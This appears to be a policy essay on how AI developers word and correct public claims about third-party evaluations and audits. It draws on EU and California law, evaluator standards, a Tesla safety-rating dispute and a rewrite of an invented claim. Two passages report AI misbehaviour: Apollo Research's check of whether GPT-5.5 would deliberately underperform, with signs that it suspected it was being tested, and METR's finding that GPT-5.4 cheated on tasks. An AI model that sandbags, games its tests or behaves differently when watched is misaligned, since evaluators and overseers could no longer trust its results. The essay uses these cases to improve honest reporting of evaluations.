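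Under the Code, outside evaluators should have suitable qualifications, access and resources, and should work without interference. But people can still disagree about how much access and time is enough. The public may see only a summary of the report, and the Code calls for publishing one only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code has no fines of its own, but under the AI Act the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is giving misleading information in response to a formal request from the Commission. The American bans instead cover what developers tell the public.

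A company that has signed the EU Code can truthfully say so, but calling itself "EU-approved" would be false, because following the Code isn't conclusive proof that it complies with the AI Act. It should also say which chapters it signed. As of September 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains the provisions on outside evaluators, so xAI could fairly mention them, but saying only "we signed the EU Code" would omit the fact that it didn't sign the other chapters.

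### Registered auditors and designated verifiers in California

Two California laws signed in September 2026 regulate AI auditors. One creates a public registry of them (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count, but testing a chatbot with 300 harmful prompts probably wouldn't.

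To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. It mustn't audit its own work or have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can charge normal fees. Anyone who had a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months can't work on the audit, and auditors can't seek a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

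AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to include the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. This is the information customers most often lack. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must at least consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. Verifiers can charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. Their annual report to the agency and the legislature must cover their methods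 and finances, but needn't describe what they found at any particular company.

Companies don't have to hire these verifiers, and the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be to pass. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have had a new commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond those minimums. In the final version, the agency considers existing standards when it writes criteria for choosing verifiers.

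### Does registration make audits more reliable?

BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, testified in support of AB 1405, saying that clear criteria for independence and professional conduct could strengthen trust in audits. The firm has a commercial interest in that trust, but the criteria could help customers too. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft, arguing that a registry without clear standards would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing.

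The final law addresses part of the Chamber's objection, because it has fuller rules on independence than the early drafts. But it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may not be any for frontier AI.

A register will make some false claims easier to expose. A customer can look up an auditor's registration number, and an auditor's employees are legally protected if they report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

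The register is much less likely to expose a weak audit. AB 1405 doesn't require the state to test an auditor's competence before issuing a number, or to repeat any of the auditor's work. The state may investigate when it receives a complaint, but customers who don't have access to the report won't know what to complain about. Gujarat's pollution auditors also held government certificates, which helped little while the regulator barely looked at their reports.

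Registration could also make a weak audit look official. An auditor has to display its registration number in its advertisements, but the notice that California doesn't endorse registered auditors is required only on the agency's website. Someone who reads "by a California-registered AI auditor" on a sales page may easily think the state has vouched for the work. The Chamber's worry seems justified, but publishing the reports would be a better remedy than having no register, because customers could then at least read what the auditor hadn't been able to check.

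SB 813 could lend a review more authority, because the state will judge a verifier's expertise before designating it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A lenient certificate could then have been very valuable to a developer. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" an injured person's lawsuit, so that person can argue that the audit was poor. The law also specifies that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system, so a developer that called its model "California-approved" would be making a false claim.

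### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

No federal law yet requires these audits. Goyal and colleagues noted in late November 2026 that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill in the House of Representatives and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Until a version becomes law, a company that says it is "compliant with the FRONTIER Act" can only mean that it has chosen to follow a draft.

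In preparation for a federal law, Illinois will let developers comply with its Act by meeting federal rules that the state has designated, but only if those rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the Act requires.

NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord. They pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. A signatory that doesn't hire an auditor or evaluator won't be fined under the Accord, but it might be liable under consumer law if it advertised the promise without meaning to keep it.

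A company that signed the Accord could truthfully say it had promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on its safety practices, but it couldn't claim to be independently audited until an audit had been done. Saying that it "meets federal safety requirements" would also be misleading, because the Accord doesn't create any.

### "Audited under Illinois law" and "assessed under the Accord"

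If in 2029 one large developer advertises that it has been "audited under Illinois law" and another that it has been "assessed under the White House Accord", the two claims may sound much the same to a customer.

The first developer's customers can expect to find a signed report on its website, with an account of the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and the reasons for any redactions. The auditor should have had no financial interest in the developer and should have seen the records it reasonably needed. But the phrase would still be true if the auditor had found serious violations, because Illinois requires an audit but not a good result. Customers need to read the auditor's conclusion, and even a favourable one would cover the company's compliance, not the safety of its model.

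Customers who read "Assessed under the Accord" learn only that some outsider did some work. The second developer might have let a team examine its records for six months or given a specialist a few days with one model. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before its public release, and that SecureBio got four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall.

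The reported pledge doesn't set a minimum length or level of access for an assessment, and nobody has the job of deciding whether one is good enough. A developer might therefore count a test like this, though a critic could object that it examines a model, while the Accord refers to safety practices. Before relying on the second phrase, a customer would have to ask the developer who did the assessment and what they saw, and the developer could decline to answer.

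## Writing, updating and correcting a claim

A developer can answer most of these questions before customers ask them, but it has to plan for that before testing starts. After delivering its report, an evaluator has little influence over how the developer describes the work. By then the developer also knows the results and may resist wording it would have accepted before testing.

### Settling the terms before the tests

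*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement between a developer and an evaluator cover four subjects in particular: access, security and the handling of information, independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection for the evaluator. If the developer plans to advertise the work, the agreement should also cover what the developer may say about the results.

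That clause can be short. The developer may name the evaluator and quote its conclusion, but must send the evaluator any new wording before using it and stop using the conclusion if the evaluator withdraws it. The evaluator may publish its own account.

SecureBio's published practices are one example of such terms. It sends its reports to developers before publication so they can point out confidential business information. Developers may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, "to avoid our findings being taken out of context".

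The developer still needs a fair chance to point out mistakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies comment at fixed points in the process, and that the auditor log the comments and include them in the final record where appropriate. If the developer says the auditor tested version 0.9 rather than 1.0, the auditor should check and correct the report if the developer is right. The auditor doesn't have to change a paragraph because the developer thinks it makes the company look careless.

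The agreement should also state what will count as a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and success criteria before the results are known, which is accepted good practice in the sciences. Otherwise either side can change the pass mark afterwards, and the developer has more reason to do so.

Evaluators often lose their special access when the model launches. An evaluator that can't use later versions can't tell whether the claim still holds, so the developer should provide access for as long as it advertises the result.

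### Drafting and confirming the wording

A developer is less likely to exaggerate if it starts with the evaluator's conclusion, including its limits, than if it starts with an attractive phrase and looks for evidence to support it. The developer can then shorten the conclusion, stopping before a cut would change what a customer believes.

A claim based on a test result should state the test's budget and setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a hacking test by AISI, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that budget and setup, not as a ceiling on what the model can do. A developer could accurately write "the model didn't finish the attack within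 100 million tokens", but "the model can't carry out the attack" would claim more than the test showed.

The playbook also has a good example of a reassuring result that should be reported with its limitation. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison samples. A developer that reported only the correct answers would be telling a half-truth, which it could fix by adding the second finding to the same sentence.

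The developer should then ask the evaluator to confirm the wording. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, where the company would publish a summary and the auditor would attest that it is fair. The evaluator confirms only that the developer has described the evaluator's work accurately, so the developer can't present this as approval of the product. An evaluator that wants more work may let a generous sentence through, so readers should be able to compare the sentence with the evaluator's own report.

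The limits should appear beside the claim everywhere it's made, including in advertisements and social media posts. A link can lead to the full report, but customers shouldn't have to follow it to learn that the evaluator tested a different version. The developer also needs to give the date of the tests and the date it last checked that the claim still applied.

### Withdrawing and correcting it

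Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. A developer can still choose its own triggers in advance, and withdraw or weaken its advertising claims when one of them occurs.

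When a trigger occurs, the developer should remove or amend the claim that day. If the claim stays up while the developer decides whether the change matters, the developer has a reason to decide slowly. An amendment is often enough, such as a note that the result applies to version 1.0 and that nobody has tested version 1.1. If the evaluator finds a mistake that undermines its conclusion, the developer should withdraw the claim.

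A correction should appear in the same place as the claim and be about as prominent. It should include the old wording, how long it was up, what was wrong with it and what is true now. Business customers may have relied on the claim when they signed a contract, so the developer should write to them directly. SecureBio publishes errata when it discovers an error in a report or changes its opinion, and developers could do the same on their sales pages.

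The evaluator also needs the right to correct the developer in public. It may be the only outsider who knows that a claim is wrong, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent it from saying so. The contract could give the developer two working days to identify confidential details in a proposed correction before the evaluator publishes it. Evaluators make mistakes too, so the developer could publish a reply, but it would still have to add a link from the original claim to the correction.

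This right may not help an evaluator much if it depends on the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access were rated at most partially independent. One of them, from the Masakhane research community, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the help of free credits from OpenAI. It published independently, but losing access would have stopped the work. The study doesn't report that OpenAI threatened this. The sample was small and came from public documents, but the problem could affect any evaluator that uses a developer's systems. A contract should therefore forbid the developer from cutting off access because of a correction.

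### What existing guidance asks for

ISAE 3000, the most established of the documents compared here, is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the standard suits AI well, and explains that it distinguishes between the party responsible for what is examined, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who does it. BABL AI has a commercial interest in that argument, but the standard's reporting rules are useful.

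An ISAE 3000 report must identify the subject, the criteria and the level of assurance. It must also summarise the work, describe any significant limitations where appropriate, state that the practitioner met independence requirements, and give a conclusion, a signature and a date. If the report appears in a longer document, the practitioner must read the rest for material inconsistencies. The practitioner must also respond to newly learned facts that might have changed the report if known at the time. This duty covers a mistake discovered later, but not an update the developer has since made to the product.

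SecureBio and some other evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum working conditions for evaluators. The current version dates from December 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, it calls for evaluators to have enough access, computing power and time, and to control the scope, methods and presentation of results. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. SecureBio lists errata and separate publication as additions to AEF-1, which suggests that the standard doesn't require either.

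In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests for dangerous abilities. Its first version covers chemical and biological risks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes STREAM as a template with worked examples that let outsiders see whether a report has enough detail to judge the test. The survey also finds that developers and researchers follow reporting standards unevenly, and that hardly anyone audits whether they do.

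OpenAI's playbook has the most useful advice on tests of AI agents. It recommends that evaluators report the claim being tested, the model and its safeguards, the tools, the budget, and their checks for cheating, refusals and faulty questions. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, for example, excluding successes that came from cheating cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. The playbook doesn't cover who paid or who approved the report, which would help show the developer's influence over the test. It also doesn't cover how to correct a claim about the report.

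The Frontier Model Forum's report, by contrast, mainly describes what its members do or have considered, and states that it doesn't prescribe standards. It does warn against "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence", and calling a model safe because a short test found no problems makes that mistake.

| Guidance | Status | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | Adopted standard, binding on practitioners who report under it | Criteria, level of assurance, work done, limitations, conclusion, signature and date | The fee, AI test methods and later changes to the product |
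| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard that some evaluators have adopted | Access, resources, control of the analysis, conflicts of interest and transparency about methods | How developers may advertise the findings |
| STREAM | Proposed standard, voluntary | How a test worked, what it found and how the results informed the judgement of risk | The evaluator's contract and later corrections |
| OpenAI's playbook | One developer's recommendations | The claim, tested system, budget, elicitation and validity checks | Payment, approval of the text and corrections |
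| Frontier Model Forum's report | Description of members' practices | Types of assessment, expertise, access and security | The wording and correction of public claims |

In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, published non-binding advice on best practice for third-party evaluators, whom it considers crucial to building trust in AI.

A developer could produce a good report by combining the reporting rules of ISAE 3000, the working conditions of AEF-1 and the technical details in OpenAI's playbook. It would still have no rule for what its sales page says about the report. The American car industry has had such a rule for years.

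### Tesla and the five-star rating

The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), crash-tests new cars and rates them from one to five stars. Carmakers must show the ratings on the window stickers of new cars, and they like to advertise good ones. In its advertising guidelines, NHTSA warns carmakers not to describe the ratings with words such as "safest" or "perfect".

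In October 2018 Tesla published a blog post saying that its Model 3 had "the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle ever tested by NHTSA". The car had earned five stars in every category, but Tesla had also used NHTSA's published data to compare it with other cars. Within days the agency responded publicly that it doesn't distinguish between cars beyond the five-star rating, so no five-star car is the "safest".

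NHTSA's chief counsel, Jonathan Morrison, then wrote to Tesla on 17 October, asking it to stop making the claims. His main technical objection was that the frontal test can't show how a car would do against a much heavier one, because the car hits a fixed barrier, which represents a crash with a similar car. NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles within about 250 pounds of each other. Morrison also referred the matter to the FTC.

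Tesla's deputy general counsel, Al Prescott, replied on 31 October that the statements were neither untrue nor misleading. He wrote that Tesla had based them on actual test results and NHTSA's own method of calculating injury risk, and that they gave buyers fair and objective information for comparing five-star cars. Tesla saw no need to withdraw the post. The letters became public in 2019 through a freedom of information request, and the FTC doesn't appear to have announced any action over the claim.

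NHTSA had the stronger argument about this claim, though Tesla had a reasonable point that buyers may well want to know which of two five-star cars did better. Even if Tesla's arithmetic was right, many people would take "lowest probability of injury" to mean in any crash, which the tests couldn't establish. Tesla also used the agency's name to support a ranking the agency hadn't made and didn't accept.

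An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule and still let developers discuss the data. A developer could publish its own comparison of evaluation results if it labelled the comparison as its own and explained the method. It couldn't write that the evaluator had found its model to be the safest unless the evaluator had reached that conclusion.

NHTSA is in a much better position than most AI evaluators to insist on such a rule. It buys its test cars from dealers, publishes the ratings itself and can contradict Tesla without Tesla's permission. But it couldn't make Tesla take the post down. When a guideline has no penalty, correcting a false claim depends mostly on the evaluator replying in public, which is one more reason to protect evaluators' right to do so.

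### Rewriting the invented claim

Suppose the invented evaluator, here called Example Evaluations, tested version 0.9 of the assistant from 2 to 13 March 2026. The developer launched version 1.0 on 7 April, and updated the model and added web browsing on 19 May. At launch it could have replaced "independently audited and certified safe" with this sentence:

> Example Evaluations, a firm we paid, sent 300 harmful prompts to a pre-release version of this assistant in March 2026 and recorded no harmful answers.

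A short disclosure would go directly underneath:

> The firm tested version 0.9 from 2 to 13 March. The version on sale is 1.0, and we list the differences here. An assistant that failed on one in 100 such prompts could still have passed. The test did not cover long conversations or determined attackers. Our contract allowed us to edit the firm's report, but we have let the firm publish the original. Separately, Example Certification has certified our system for managing AI to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, but it did not test the assistant.

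| Original | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "independently" | "a firm we paid", with the right to edit disclosed below | Customers would assume that the evaluator controlled its report |
| "audited" | "sent 300 harmful prompts" | The evaluator had too little access for an audit, and the new words describe what it did |
| "certified" | A separate sentence naming the certifier, the standard and the management system | The certificate concerns how the company works, and the certifier didn't test the assistant |
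| "safe" | "recorded no harmful answers" | "Safe" covers harms that nobody tested for, and "recorded" allows for answers that the scoring missed |
| No version or date | "a pre-release version", "in March 2026" | Customers can see that the result may not apply to the current product |

The developer can't improve the evaluator's contract after the fact, but it can let the evaluator publish the original report so that readers can check for changes. If the developer refused, it would have to leave that part out of the disclosure, and readers would have good reason to trust the result less.

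In the invented case the old phrase stayed on the page after the update. If the developer noticed the problem on 1 June, it could publish this notice:

> We corrected this page on 1 June 2026. From 7 April until then, it called the assistant "independently audited and certified safe". That was wrong. A firm we paid tested a pre-release version with 300 prompts, under a contract that let us edit its report. Nobody has certified that the assistant is safe. On 19 May we updated the model and let the assistant browse the web. No outside evaluator has tested this version. You can turn browsing off in the settings. Example Evaluations will test the new version this month and publish the results whatever they are.

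The notice covers a test result that was accurate in March but went out of date in May, and the claim "certified safe", which was never true. If the developer wrote only that "our certification no longer reflects the latest version", customers would think the assistant had once been certified safe. The notice also includes steps customers can take about the untested feature while they wait.

A developer that promises a new test has to update the page again if the results are bad or the test doesn't happen.

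### Objections to strict disclosure

Developers may worry that publishing details of a test will expose trade secrets or help criminals, and some details would. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating an evaluation's purpose and the context its results apply to, because readers need both to interpret the results. As AISI summarises it, the article argues for maximum transparency except about sensitive material, such as datasets about weapons or cyberattacks and insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions could also spoil future tests.

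The rewritten claim contains nothing of this kind. A criminal gains very little from knowing the evaluator's name, the dates, the number of prompts and who paid. Disclosure is harder when, for example, an evaluator has found a way past a filter that the developer has not yet fixed. The developer could then delay publishing the details, say that it is withholding something, and let the evaluator state whether the missing part affects the conclusion.

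Somebody also has to decide what is too dangerous to publish. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information using a set list or after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. This is more credible than leaving the decision to the developer, which might call results dangerous because they are embarrassing. OpenAI's playbook makes its recommended disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception broad enough to justify withholding almost anything.

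A more serious objection is that strict rules could discourage voluntary testing. A developer that never invites an evaluator has no claims to correct and no risk of an unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for audits that nobody can yet deliver would encourage people to cut corners. If the rules made outside testing seem too risky, customers could have less information than they do now.

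However, most of the procedure applies only when a developer advertises the result. A developer can commission a private test, fix the faults and say nothing about it. That would at least improve the product, but it would also let developers advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Allowing the evaluator to publish in every case would prevent this, but would probably discourage some developers from commissioning tests. No study has measured how large that effect would be.

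Some evidence suggests that firm terms don't drive every developer away. SecureBio has published its own reports on pre-release models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is one evaluator, with expertise that few others have, working with a company under heavy public pressure. A less well-known evaluator might not get the same terms. A sensible compromise is to ask more of developers as their claims get stronger. Any developer can give a name, a date and a version, and only those that want to say "audited" need to pay for an audit.

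Critics could also say that the exercise is pointless because customers don't read qualifications. Tesla's 2013 announcement that its Model S had achieved a record safety rating of "5.4 stars" supports them. The same sentence explained that NHTSA doesn't publish ratings above five, but many people remembered the 5.4.

This is a good reason to put the most important limits in the claim itself. A customer who reads only the first few words of the rewritten sentence learns that the developer paid a firm, and doesn't see the words "audited" or "safe". The disclosure underneath is mainly for the minority who read it, such as corporate buyers, journalists and competitors, who may notice a problem and tell others.

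A developer can test how customers will understand a claim by showing a draft to a few hundred of them, asking what they believe the evaluator did and found, and comparing their answers with the evaluator's report. If many of them think that somebody approved the assistant, the claim needs more work, even if every word is accurate.

### What accuracy requires and what is a policy choice

Accuracy alone would require much of this. The developer can't use "audited", "certified" or "safe" without the evidence those words imply. It has to say which version was evaluated and when if the product has since changed in a way that matters, stop using results that no longer apply, and correct statements that turn out to be false. If it calls the evaluator independent, it has to disclose any payment or editing right that would change how customers understand the word.

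Other parts of the procedure are policy choices, because a developer could write an accurate claim without them. These include asking the evaluator to confirm the claim, publishing the evaluator's report, giving the evaluator a right of public correction, testing on fixed dates, allowing two days to review a correction and writing to each business customer. These measures make mistakes less likely and easier to discover, but they take time and money, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a small company should have to adopt them all.

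The evaluator's right to correct a claim publicly is the strongest candidate for a general rule. It would place almost no burden on a truthful developer, since the evaluator would rarely need to use it. Confirming every sentence in advance takes more work, and a developer that publishes dozens of advertisements a week might reasonably agree on a few standard sentences with its evaluator instead.

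"An outside firm tested this version in March" is true even if the developer paid for the test. Whether the developer must also mention the payment to be accurate depends on what customers already assume. Corporate buyers may expect developers to pay their evaluators, but many members of the public probably don't, and under US advertising law, companies are generally expected to disclose connections that would surprise their audience. On a public sales page, the developer should therefore include the words "a firm we paid".
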